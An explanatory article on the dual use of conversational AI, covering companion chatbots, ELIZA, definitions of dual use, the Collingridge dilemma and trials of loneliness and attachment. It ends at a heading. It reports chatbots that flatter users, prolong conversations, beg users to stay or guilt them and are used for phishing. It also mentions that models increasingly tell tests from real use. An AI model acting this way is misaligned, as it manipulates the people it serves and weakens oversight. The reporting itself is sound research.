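# Dual use of conversational AI: benefits, misuse and design guidelines

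## What conversational agents are and how they can serve good and bad ends

A conversational agent is software that holds a dialogue with a person, in text or speech. Most now run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of its input. People use these agents to draft letters, revise algebra, argue about vaccines and talk through a divorce. Fraudsters and propagandists use them too, and some users come to rely on them in ways that are bad for them. A technology is "dual use" when the same ability serves both helpful and harmful ends. Governments and companies are writing rules for conversational agents while researchers still disagree about how common the harms are. This is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a technology become known only once it is no longer easy to change.

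### Companions and assistants

A companion chatbot is a conversational agent built or used for a continuing social relationship. It usually has a persona (a name, a personality and often a face) and a memory of earlier conversations. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples. Companies market general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as tools for many tasks.

Users pay little attention to the distinction between general-purpose assistants and companion chatbots. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users who spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 such users at length. Some confided in ChatGPT, and some used Replika for help with writing. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that about a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional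 companion, and about a tenth of Replika users wanted practical help from it.

Heavy users are a poor guide to everyone else, but broader surveys show the same pattern. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. A third of that group consider the chatbot a friend. *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* (Novak, 2026) cites Pew Research figures showing that 3% of US adults use Character.ai and 44% use ChatGPT. Even allowing for other companion apps, most Americans who get company from a chatbot probably get it from a general-purpose assistant.

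Emotional support looks much less common when measured by conversation rather than by user. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) cites reports from general-purpose platforms such as ChatGPT and Claude in which it accounts for about 3% of all interactions. This is compatible with the survey figures, because a survey counts someone who talks to an assistant about her father on one bad night as a user of emotional support, even if she also asked it for forty recipes.

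Sources differ on which systems count as companions. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) covers only apps marketed as companions. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, the report of a Stanford workshop co-organised with Anthropic, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". The second view fits the evidence better, though the first is easier to write into a statute because a regulator can read an advertisement more easily than a private chat. But marketing is becoming a weaker guide as companions appear inside other products. *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), a report by the campaign group Public Citizen, describes a companion mode with animated characters that xAI added to its assistant Grok, and AI companions that Meta released on Facebook and Instagram.

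### From ELIZA to the assistants of 2026

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the first famous conversational agent, ELIZA, between 1964 and 1966. The program looked for a pattern in the user's typed sentence and rearranged the words into a question. When nothing matched, it gave a stock reply such as "Please go on." Its best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects a patient's statements back. Weizenbaum later explained that this role hid the program's lack of knowledge. A psychiatrist who asks to hear about San Francisco's fishing fleet does not seem ill-informed, because the patient assumes the question has a purpose.

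Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, a machine's words, and never set out to build a chatbot. He was already interested in this in 1962, when he published a short article on how to make a computer "appear intelligent" with a simple strategy for a board game.

The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* page lists three reactions to ELIZA that shocked its creator: people wanted to talk to the program in private, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some believed that it had solved the problem of understanding language. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes his later conclusion that very short exposures could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". This is one man's observation, with no count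 of the users who were unaffected. It nevertheless gave the field a lasting idea, the ELIZA effect, which is the tendency to read understanding or feeling into a program because its output resembles a person's. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) grants that the effect "has its place", since ELIZA's users had to play along for the exchange to work, but argues that the plain meaning of ChatGPT's replies can encourage users to misunderstand how it works and what it can do.

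Other scripted programs followed ELIZA. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) describes PARRY, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby produced in 1971 to simulate a paranoid patient. Its architecture was much like ELIZA's, but it also had a simulated state of mind that shaped its answers. Progress was then slow for decades. In the 2010s, voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa brought spoken dialogue to phones and homes, mostly for short commands.

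Replika launched in 2017. Manoli and colleagues report that it grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to over 30 million by August 2024. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites the company's figure of more than 40 million in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many people still talk to it. Engineers who had helped create Google's LaMDA language model founded Character.AI, where users choose among characters, some fictional and some modelled on real people. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and had 100 million users within two months.

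Shevlin's *All too human?*, written early in this wave, reserved the term "Social AI" for systems whose main purpose is to meet social needs. It excluded ChatGPT, partly because ChatGPT could not retain enough of a long dialogue to sustain a relationship. That limit has largely gone, since the main assistants of 2026 can carry memories from one conversation to the next. They can also speak aloud. Shevlin's other category, "Indirect Social AI", has held up better. It covers systems that people use socially although their makers intended something else. He warned that such systems might escape regulation aimed only at companions.

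### How "dual use" reached language technology

The oldest sense of "dual use" is military. The European Union's export rules apply the term to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. Nuclear physics is the standard example because it led to both power stations and the atomic bomb.

Biologists came to use the term "dual use" differently, for a single piece of research with a large possible benefit and a large possible harm, whether or not it had a military use. The 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States drew attention to research that terrorists might exploit. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council defined the research of concern as work that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly divert to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. One team reconstructed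 the 1918 influenza virus in 2005. Others later altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between mammals, and justified the work as preparation for a pandemic. A US freeze on federal funding for such work lasted until 2017.

Dirk Hovy and Shannon Spruit brought the term "dual use" to language technology in 2016 and widened it to include the unintended consequences of research. In *Thorny Roses* (2023), Kaffee, Arora and colleagues objected that this wording left out malice, and proposed defining dual use as the "malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful intent". They had surveyed researchers and practitioners in the field about a draft definition. Of the 256 people who began the survey, 48 finished it; 56% of those agreed with the draft, but most found it too vague and asked for clearer terms. Kaffee and colleagues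 also drew on an older argument that an overly broad definition makes the risks unmanageable. Focusing on intent gives researchers a narrower problem to consider before publishing, namely who might misuse their work and for what purpose. Respondents who worked on dialogue systems rated their tasks 3.8 out of 5 for vulnerability to misuse and named surveillance and crime as the dangers, though the number of answers per area was small.

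Kaffee and colleagues' definition of dual use explicitly excludes unintended secondary harms, such as gender bias in machine translation. It would also exclude a companion chatbot that leaves a lonely person lonelier, because nobody has maliciously reused the chatbot. Their checklist for authors has eight questions, covering intended use, surveillance, military application, oppression, deliberate manipulation and the institutional support available. A team could answer all eight honestly and still release a product that harms people while working as designed.

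van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, kept the broader sense for a survey of 23 researchers who work on systems that produce text. One of the issues they raised was persuasion: text that changes behaviour can help people quit smoking, or push them towards something bad for them. One respondent called the whole question "ridiculous", since matches, hammers and kitchen sinks have bad uses too. Van Miltenburg answered that academics hold a privileged position and owe society some thought about what they build. That is fair as far as it goes, but it says little about companies. A stronger reply is that a hammer's maker has no part in any particular blow, while the provider of a chatbot (the company that offers it to the public) typically runs the system behind every conversation and can change how it behaves for millions of people at once. For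 conversational agents the broad sense is the more useful one, provided that deliberate and accidental harms stay apart within it.

### Three routes to harm

*A user or a third party misuses the agent.* For example, a scammer has it write phishing messages tailored to each target. Three of van Miltenburg's respondents raised this use. The victim may never have used a chatbot. Kaffee and colleagues' definition fits this case best.

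*The provider turns the agent against its users.* Suppose a company instructs its companion chatbot to steer conversations towards income, health or politics, and sells the answers. The user sees the same friendly character as before. One of Kaffee and colleagues' respondents raised a similar concern, asking how "a corporation or government" could use a system to surveil people. Kaffee and colleagues' definition of dual use covers a harmless product that its owner later corrupts, but not one built for surveillance from the start, because they exclude technology whose primary use is harmful.

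An assistant's design can harm users without anyone intending it. Suppose a student asks for help with an essay, mentions that she is panicking, and gets a kind reply. The next time, she brings up the panic before the essay. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* describes this shift from seeking help with a task to seeking comfort as a common by-product of everyday use, with earlier exchanges making later ones more likely. The student has become dependent if she ends up relying on the assistant more without enjoying it more or feeling better.

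Design harm is the hardest of these to establish. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) hypothesises that causes such as training a system towards the wrong objective lead to harms such as reduced autonomy and poorer human relationships, but leaves these links for others to test. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) lists several suspect features, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and prolonging conversations. It finds little evidence so far that such features cause emotional harm across a population, but growing evidence that chatbot use and such harm occur together.

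Responsibility can also shift over time. A provider that tunes its chatbot to keep people talking, unaware that this hurts some of them, has a design problem. If it learns of the harm and continues because long conversations make money, that is much closer to misuse. Design problems and misuse need different remedies, because banning a fraudster's account does nothing for the student and a gentler design does little to stop fraud.

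### Features that help and harm

Companion chatbots and assistants share most of their important features. Manoli and colleagues found that users of both ChatGPT and Replika liked some humanlike qualities, such as emotional resonance and personalised replies, and some that no human has, such as constant availability and endless tolerance. Linthicum lists reduced loneliness, practice in social skills and support for people with few other options among the possible benefits, and traces dependency, isolation and manipulation to the same design features. The table shows the possible effects of each feature, not how often they occur.

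| Feature | Benefit it makes possible | Harm it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Support at 3 a.m., when friends are asleep and clinics closed | Less reason to call a friend, and a habit that grows |
| Memory | No need to explain a bereavement, or a weakness in algebra, twice | A store of confidences open to exploitation; a bond that is harder to leave |
| Warmth | Less shame about raising a painful subject | Agreement when the user needs contradiction |
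| Fluent argument | Patient, specific answers to a false belief | An equally fluent case for a falsehood or a fraud |
| Persona | Rehearsal of a hard conversation; room to explore an identity | Impersonation of a real person; simulated feelings that a user takes for real ones |

Users who want a chatbot to have a persona will create one even if the provider has not. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of posts on a large online forum, found talk of naming ChatGPT in 3.6% of posts about companionship, compared with 0.8% of posts overall. Writing rules is also difficult because the benefits and harms are hard to separate. Shortening a chatbot's memory may weaken an unhealthy attachment, but it also means that a grieving user has to explain their situation again every evening.

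Whether the benefits or the harms prevail has to be measured, and no single method can settle it. A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so it can show that a chatbot caused a change, at least for the people, product and weeks studied. Surveys and usage records show how many people do something and who they are. If heavy users are lonelier, however, it is hard to tell from these data whether loneliness led to the chatbot use or resulted from it. A case report can show that a harm is possible, and sometimes how it unfolded, but not how common it is. Natural experiments use real events that researchers did not arrange, such as a provider's sudden change to a companion's personality. They allow researchers to study the loss of attachments that no ethics board would let them break, though other things may have changed in the same week. Audits test the product itself, and can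 establish that a chatbot begs users to stay when they say goodbye, but not how this affects the users who stay.

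## Why it is hard to set rules before the harms are known

David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, a society must know about them while it can still change the technology, and that this is seldom the case.

### Collingridge's argument and his remedy

The first half of the dilemma is that early in a technology's life, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it was still easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol.

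The second half is a problem of power, because by the time a technology's effects are plain, changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Other technologies are built around the first, so changing it means changing many of them too. Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, puts more weight on the people and firms who have come to profit from the technology and will defend it. According to Genus and Stirling's reading of Collingridge, competition makes the problem worse because rivals racing to improve the same kind of product stop looking for a different kind.

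Collingridge argued that people who decide about a new technology act under ignorance, meaning that they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone attach a probability to each. He therefore didn't think better forecasting would help. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people learn by finding and correcting their mistakes, he recommended decisions that are easy to correct, which he called "corrigible". A decision is highly corrigible if a mistake can be found quickly and cheaply, does little damage in the meantime and costs little to undo. In practice this means taking small steps, keeping several alternatives available, avoiding large sunk costs and continuing to monitor a technology after it is established.

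Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive, and *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) bases an objection on this. No developer can spend everything on detecting and correcting errors, so someone has to decide how much is enough. That requires an estimate of how bad the errors will be, which Collingridge said nobody could have. In 1908, for example, nobody could have predicted the need for a system to monitor car exhaust or estimated what it would cost.

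Croy answered that ignorance comes in degrees. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. When little is known, he suggested, developers should pursue a range of options and make sure that some of them can be corrected. Conversational agents are closer to the case of the electric car, because regulators can draw on what is already known. Therapists know something about dependence, and police know a good deal about fraud.

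Parson also considers the dilemma real but less of an obstacle than it sounds, citing four decades of environmental and safety regulation. Rich democracies controlled many pollutants from new technologies because the chemistry was already familiar. Regulation often lagged, with millions of polluting cars on the road before their emissions were controlled, but it did catch up. Civil aviation is hard to analyse in advance, yet it became very safe because precaution was built into equipment, training and routine.

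Some of the cases that went badly involved a mechanism of harm that nobody had recognised before. In others, the risk depended mainly on how people responded to the technology, and Parson gives the example of how smartphones and social media affect adolescents' social behaviour. In still others, the technology was so loosely defined that rules missed their target, and Parson's example is artificial intelligence. By this reasoning, a chatbot that gradually replaces someone's friends is much harder to understand than one that writes phishing messages, because phishing is an old kind of fraud.

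### Why conversational agents are a difficult case

Harms from chatbots are hard for outsiders to see because conversations are private and the provider keeps the records. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), the Virginia legislative report that found little evidence so far of harm across a population, describes an "information asymmetry" in which companies guard their data and test results, so governments and independent researchers have to collect their own slowly and often indirectly.

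The effects may also build up slowly. *AI Systems that Perform Intimacy Need New Governance Frameworks* (Hayes, 2026) describes a Canadian citizens' assembly of people aged 17 to 23, who thought chatbots shape trust, dependence and thinking gradually, in ways that are hard to notice at the time. A group discussion can't establish that this is true, but if it is, a trial lasting a few weeks could miss most of the effect, and users' own reports would be a poor way to detect it early.

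The product also keeps changing while researchers study it. If a trial of a companion chatbot takes 18 months from recruitment to publication, and the provider replaces the underlying model twice in that time, the findings may still apply to the newest version, but someone has to check. Testing before release doesn't solve this problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that performance on such tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from actual use.

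It is also hard to decide what to regulate, because many people use general-purpose assistants for company. JCOTS concluded that policy should not treat "AI companions" as a separate class. But a rule for every chatbot would also cover uses unrelated to companionship, such as asking about a tax form.

The power problem takes an unusual form with conversational agents. In one respect they are far easier to correct than cars, because a provider that hosts its own model can update every copy at once. But Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) have been published for anyone to download and run.

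The obstacles to changing a hosted product are mostly human. A business may depend on long conversations, and a school may have planned its lessons around a tutor. A correction that is trivial for an engineer can feel like a loss to users who are attached to a particular companion (evidence from companions that providers have altered or withdrawn appears later). Attachment can also form before there is good evidence about the product, so there may be little or no time when change is both easy and well informed.

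### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem for AI in general, the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report makes no policy recommendations.

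Collingridge worried that technologies become entrenched, and Bengio and colleagues add that interventions can too. For example, an age-check requirement creates a market for companies that check ages, and those companies will have reason to defend the requirement whether or not it protects anyone.

The evidence on companion apps gives lawmakers little to go on. Tens of millions of people use these apps, and a small minority of them seem to grow lonelier and less socially active. That is enough to cause concern, but it doesn't show how many of those people would have become lonelier anyway.

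Lawmakers have started to act before the harms are known. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (2026) describes companion chatbots going from a "low-risk" application to a target of regulation within six months. Knowledge of their effects can't have improved nearly as much in that time.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the two halves of the dilemma interact. Suppose a regulator is considering a limit on how long a companion chatbot may keep a conversation going. If long conversations are harmless, imposing the limit causes a loss of B = 10 in lost comfort and wasted compliance work. If they are harmful and the regulator waits, users suffer harm of H = 30, and correcting the products late adds a loss of S = 20. All three losses are measured in the same arbitrary unit.

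| | Long conversations are harmful (chance *p*) | They are harmless (chance 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0 | B = 10 |
| Wait | H + S = 50 | 0 |

The expected loss from acting now is 10 × (1 − *p*), and the expected loss from waiting is 50 × *p*. Acting has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than B/(B + H + S), which is 10/60, or about 17%. A regulator who puts the chance of harm at only one in five should still act, because the expected loss is 8 from acting and 10 from waiting.

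S is the cost of correcting a system late, after it has become entrenched. If S were zero, the threshold would be 10/40, or 25%. A higher S lowers the threshold, so the power problem is a reason to act on weaker evidence, although it is not evidence that the harm is real.

Collingridge's remedy has a larger effect. Suppose the regulator can withdraw the early rule if it proves needless, reducing the total cost of the mistake from 10 to 4. The threshold then falls to 4/54, or about 7%. At a 10% chance of harm, the reversible rule has the lowest expected cost, at 3.6, compared with 5 for waiting and 9 for a permanent rule.

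By contrast, the easier it is to fix a chatbot later, the smaller S becomes and the more reasonable it is to wait. A provider that opposes early rules has a good argument if it can show that it will be able to change its product quickly and without distressing its users.

The model's most generous assumption is that the early rule works. If the rule prevented only half the harm and the regulator still had to make the late correction, the threshold would rise from 17% to 40%. The table also counts the rule's burden of 10 only when the rule is unnecessary, but a limit on conversations takes something from contented users even if it protects others. Counting the burden in both cases raises the threshold from 17% to 20%.

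The model has other omissions that are harder to quantify. The person who loses a comforting late-night conversation is probably not the person the rule protects, so adding up their gains and losses hides a question of fairness. Waiting also has no value in the model unless the regulator learns something from it, and a ban could end the use that researchers would need to study. Collingridge would have objected to *p*, since under real ignorance nobody knows the chance of harm. The calculation is still useful for checking arguments, because anyone who says the evidence is too weak to act on is assuming something about these gains and losses and can be asked to state it.

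### Precaution and the comparison with social media

Precaution has a mild form and a strict one. The Rio Declaration of 1992 put the mild form into international environmental policy. Under this form, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against damage that may be serious or irreversible just because they lack full scientific certainty. The strict form requires the seller to prove a product is safe before selling it.

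Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) draws on the strict form. Drugs and medical devices must be proven safe before they reach the market, while information technology has generally escaped that requirement. Brookings argues that the harm screens and social media have done to children makes this difference indefensible, and that companion bots need a public health framework. An earlier commentary, Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), used the same comparison with medicine to defend barring minors from AI companions.

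People who argue for acting early usually point to social media. Alicia Demanuele and Maggie Arai of the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto argue that its safeguards came only after the harms were widespread, and that governments can still set rules for AI companions before these are deeply embedded in daily life. JCOTS concludes from the same history that companies' voluntary commitments were largely ineffective, that a lack of public data delayed action, and that science alone did not produce timely solutions.

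The comparison with social media is persuasive about timing but much less so about remedies, because knowing that governments acted late doesn't show which early rule would have worked. The products also differ in how they become entrenched. People stay on a social network partly because their friends are there, whereas someone who quits a companion chatbot leaves no other people behind, even if quitting is hard.

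A deeper problem with strict precaution is that general-purpose products are hard to prove safe. A drug has a stated use and a dose, so a trial can test whether it is safe for that use. Nobody can run an equivalent trial on an assistant that a chemistry student, a widower and a person in crisis will all use on the same evening. If providers had to prove each new version safe, they would also have a reason to keep an old model in service after building a safer one. And a rule based only on the harms of using a chatbot leaves out the harm to people who lose help they would otherwise have had.

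### Waiting for evidence and the comparison with electricity

Celeste Campos-Castillo, an associate professor of media and information, is concerned that some proposals for companion chatbots lack sufficient evidence (The State News, 2026). Experts in the same article warn that certain policies could do more harm than good. The proposals range from disclosures and crisis-service referrals to a Michigan plan to keep minors off unregulated chatbots altogether. Weak evidence is a stronger objection to the Michigan plan than to a disclosure, because a mistaken ban would do users more harm.

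At an event covered in Route Fifty's *‘More research needed’ on regulating human and AI relationships*, Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, called AI a general-purpose technology like electricity. He asked what would have happened if early users of electrical appliances had needed paperwork, certification or an age check before plugging them in.

His comparison is a better argument against rules about who may use a general technology than against rules about how companies build it. The United States had a national electrical code by 1897, when few homes had electricity, and the code regulated wiring rather than customers. A limit on manipulative design is more like that code than like a restriction on who may use electricity, although electricians in 1897 understood what starts a fire better than anyone now understands what makes a user dependent.

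The main weakness of waiting is that evidence doesn't accumulate unless someone can collect it. Providers hold the conversation records and have little commercial reason to publish bad news. JCOTS therefore recommends legislation requiring transparency from companies, partly to obtain this evidence. A government can require transparency before deciding what a chatbot should be allowed to say. This is a modest early step that many who ask for more research should be able to support.

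### Reversible rules with monitoring

Rules that are easy to change come closest to what Collingridge wanted. Parson argues that if governments must sometimes control a technology under deep uncertainty, they should be able to tighten, loosen or redirect the controls as they learn more. JCOTS likewise wants lawmakers to review the effects of chatbot legislation after enacting it. For example, a government could give a rule an expiry date and require providers to report the figures needed to decide whether to renew it.

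Parson acknowledges the drawbacks of rules that adapt quickly. They need expert agencies with room for judgement, which moves some power from elected legislatures to technical staff. Companies also need a way to challenge decisions that may change again next year. For conversational agents, monitoring the effects of intimate conversations also reduces privacy, because somebody has to collect information about them.

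A rule can also be harder to reverse than it seems. Repeal takes political effort, and a legislator who votes to remove a child-safety measure risks blame for the next tragedy. If the legislature renews an expiring rule without looking at the figures, the harm from a mistake is back at 10 and the 7% threshold no longer applies. Some harms also remain after a regulator withdraws a bad rule, such as a suicide that a better rule might have prevented.

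### Fixed prohibitions for some designs

Some advocates reject this trial and error for the most dangerous products. In *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, a winter 2026 forum in Issues in Science and Technology, the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy calls for "red lines", or categorical limits on design and use. He criticises a "fix-it-later" attitude among developers who assume they can always repair a harmful system after release. He argues that the chance of a real correction shrinks quickly when a product generates unlimited content and its maker has optimised it to hold the user's attention. He would start with a US federal ban on emotionally immersive companions for minors.

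Jonathan Zittrain and a Harvard colleague reply in the same forum that blocking access also does harm. They argue that today's teenagers will need to be fluent with these systems, and that a ban shifts attention from making reasonable chatbots to keeping certain people away from them. Under their proposal, a minor would choose the chatbot's role, such as tutor or companion, at the start of each conversation. The role would then stay fixed, with duties attached, and providers could disable some roles below a certain age. Their model is banking, where a bank cannot quietly turn a savings account into one for trading on borrowed money.

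Declaring a role for each conversational AI, such as tutor, would give a regulator something definite to check. But roles would be hardest to apply when they matter most, such as when a student tells an AI tutor that she is panicking. Ignoring her would be cruel, but the tutor would begin to change roles if it comforted her.

Age is also an imperfect boundary. A gerontologist writing in the forum points out that older people with dementia may be vulnerable to the same kinds of deception as teenagers, and JCOTS found documented emotional harms among adults as well as minors. A ban for under-18s would protect neither group, and a ban for everyone would take companions away from adults who use them without trouble.

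Prohibitions are easier to defend when they cover one behaviour instead of a whole product. Suppose a law forbids chatbots from telling children "I'll be hurt if you log off." Few users would miss that line, so the loss from a needless ban might be 1 instead of 10 in the invented example, and the threshold would drop to 1/51, or about 2%. But a provider paid for long conversations can look for another line that has the same effect.

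## Trials of companionship: loneliness, mood and attachment

People usually feel less lonely just after talking to a companion chatbot. Researchers who followed users for several weeks mostly found no lasting change in loneliness. In the largest of these trials, some people grew more attached to the chatbot while enjoying it less. Chatbots built for treatment have had better results, though mainly in comparison with no treatment.

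### Relief in the short term

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three co-authors tested whether AI companions relieve loneliness in the short term. People who talked to an AI companion felt less lonely afterwards than people who watched YouTube videos, wrote in a journal or talked to an assistant meant for tasks. Talking to a human stranger helped about as much as talking to an AI companion. As the team had predicted, feeling heard mattered more than how competently the chatbot kept up the conversation.

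Participants who used a companion every day for a week got some relief each time, but the relief didn't grow from one session to the next. In a review of the field, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) therefore calls the effect acute rather than durable. Brief relief is still a benefit, but it also gives people a reason to come back the next day, so a record of daily use can't show on its own whether a chatbot is helping them or making them dependent.

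### Daily use over several weeks

Ruo-Ning Li of the University of British Columbia (UBC) and colleagues tested whether daily chats would reduce loneliness over time. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many are at risk of loneliness. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Their paper, *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, reports that Sam helped students less than a random peer did. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted a peer were less lonely at the end, and Sam was no better than the journal. However, students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal.

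Sam's messages contained more empathy than the human partners' did, but students were more likely to reply with empathy to a person. Li suggests that people become less lonely partly by looking after someone else, which a chatbot gives them no chance to do. The trial didn't test this explanation directly. Companion apps whose characters act hurt or needy do give users something to look after, and De Freitas argues that this makes the apps harder to leave. If both are right, a needier chatbot might relieve more loneliness but also create more dependence.

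De Freitas, whose own experiments had the more favourable result, raises two fair objections to the UBC trial. The students in the peer group met their partners briefly in person before they started texting, and it is unclear whether Sam kept any memory between sessions. A partner who studies on the same campus may also help a student make other friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, adds that students have plenty of chances to meet people, so an AI companion might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

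In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing New York Times word games such as Wordle, which involved no human contact. On average, the groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. The Replika users expressed more desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. The chatbot may have created this desire or failed to satisfy an existing one, and the survey questions can't show which.

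This null result doesn't rule out a small effect, because only 155 people finished the trial, about 78 in each group. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) and would usually miss a much smaller one. An average can also hide opposite effects in different people. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their social lives, usually a good one. But their scores on a separate scale of social health didn't show this, so they may have overestimated how much Replika had changed them.

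In a follow-up survey four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 62% of the word-game players who responded said they had kept playing after it ended, compared with 22% of the Replika users. Six of the 65 Replika users who responded were still using it at that point. These results count against the idea that companion chatbots are habit-forming for nearly everyone who tries them, but they are weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion themselves.

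*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, some heard a neutral voice and others heard an engaging one. The team also varied whether people discussed personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. None of these assignments had a significant effect. People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse, but the amount of use was not randomly assigned, so this finding has the same weakness as the surveys of users discussed later. Guingrich and Graziano note that participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group that went without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

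### A trial of five degrees of warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative trial of attachment so far, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied the AI's relationship-seeking like the dose of a drug and measured the effects of each dose on people over a month. Relationship-seeking meant behaviour that invites a bond, such as humour, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and claims of lived experience.

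To set the dose, they altered the inside of a language model. A model converts text into long lists of numbers, which pass through many layers of calculation before the next word comes out. A steering vector is one more list of numbers that researchers add at one of those layers. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 examples, each of which set a relationship-seeking reply beside a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. If *h* stands for the model's own numbers at that layer and *v* for the vector, the altered model works with

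*h* + λ*v*

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model is at its warmest, at λ = −1 it is cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it is unchanged. The trial used these three settings and two halfway between them, −0.5 and 0.5. The model was Llama 3.1, which Meta has published for anyone to download.

Kirk and colleagues steered the model instead of instructing it to be friendly, because users can undo an instruction. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, whereas steered models hardly moved. In a separate test, 297 people noticed each increase in dose and found the conversations about equally coherent. Steering a model towards relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic, so some effects of the warmer versions may come from agreement rather than warmth.

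The main trial had 2,028 participants, chosen to match the UK adult population in age, gender and race. They talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether participants discussed emotional and personal topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Both samples came from the same pool, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one or the other, so comparisons between one conversation and a month of them are less reliable.

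#### Appeal

Over the month, participants rated the warmer versions an average of 7 points out of 100 more engaging and 5 points more likeable than the colder ones. The advantage shrank with time, and for engagement it fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. People had tired of the warm chatbots and come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. They found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout.

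Developers usually train chatbots on people's preferences in single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. A company that follows those preferences will make its chatbot warmer than its regular users would choose after a month of use.

#### Attachment

Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over, which was the trial's only measure of separation distress. Ratings were 6 points higher with the warmer versions. They rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones, though most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

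Growing attachment isn't a bad sign in itself. Attachment theory treats distress at separation as a normal sign of a bond, and in a good marriage attachment deepens as excitement fades. Kirk and colleagues were concerned because participants felt less understood over the month even as their attachment grew. Participants felt more understood by the warm versions than by the cold ones, but that feeling declined fastest with the warm versions.

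The researchers also used participants' behaviour to test for attachment. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing at once. Although saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, 44% did it. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. Goodbye rates did not differ significantly overall between warm and cold versions, because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye. Almost 16% of them felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

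After a month, users of the warmer versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100. They saw their chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool, and were somewhat more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious. A single conversation had no such effect on beliefs or on interest in companionship a month later. Participants noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but its memory made little difference to most outcomes.

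#### Mood and psychosocial health

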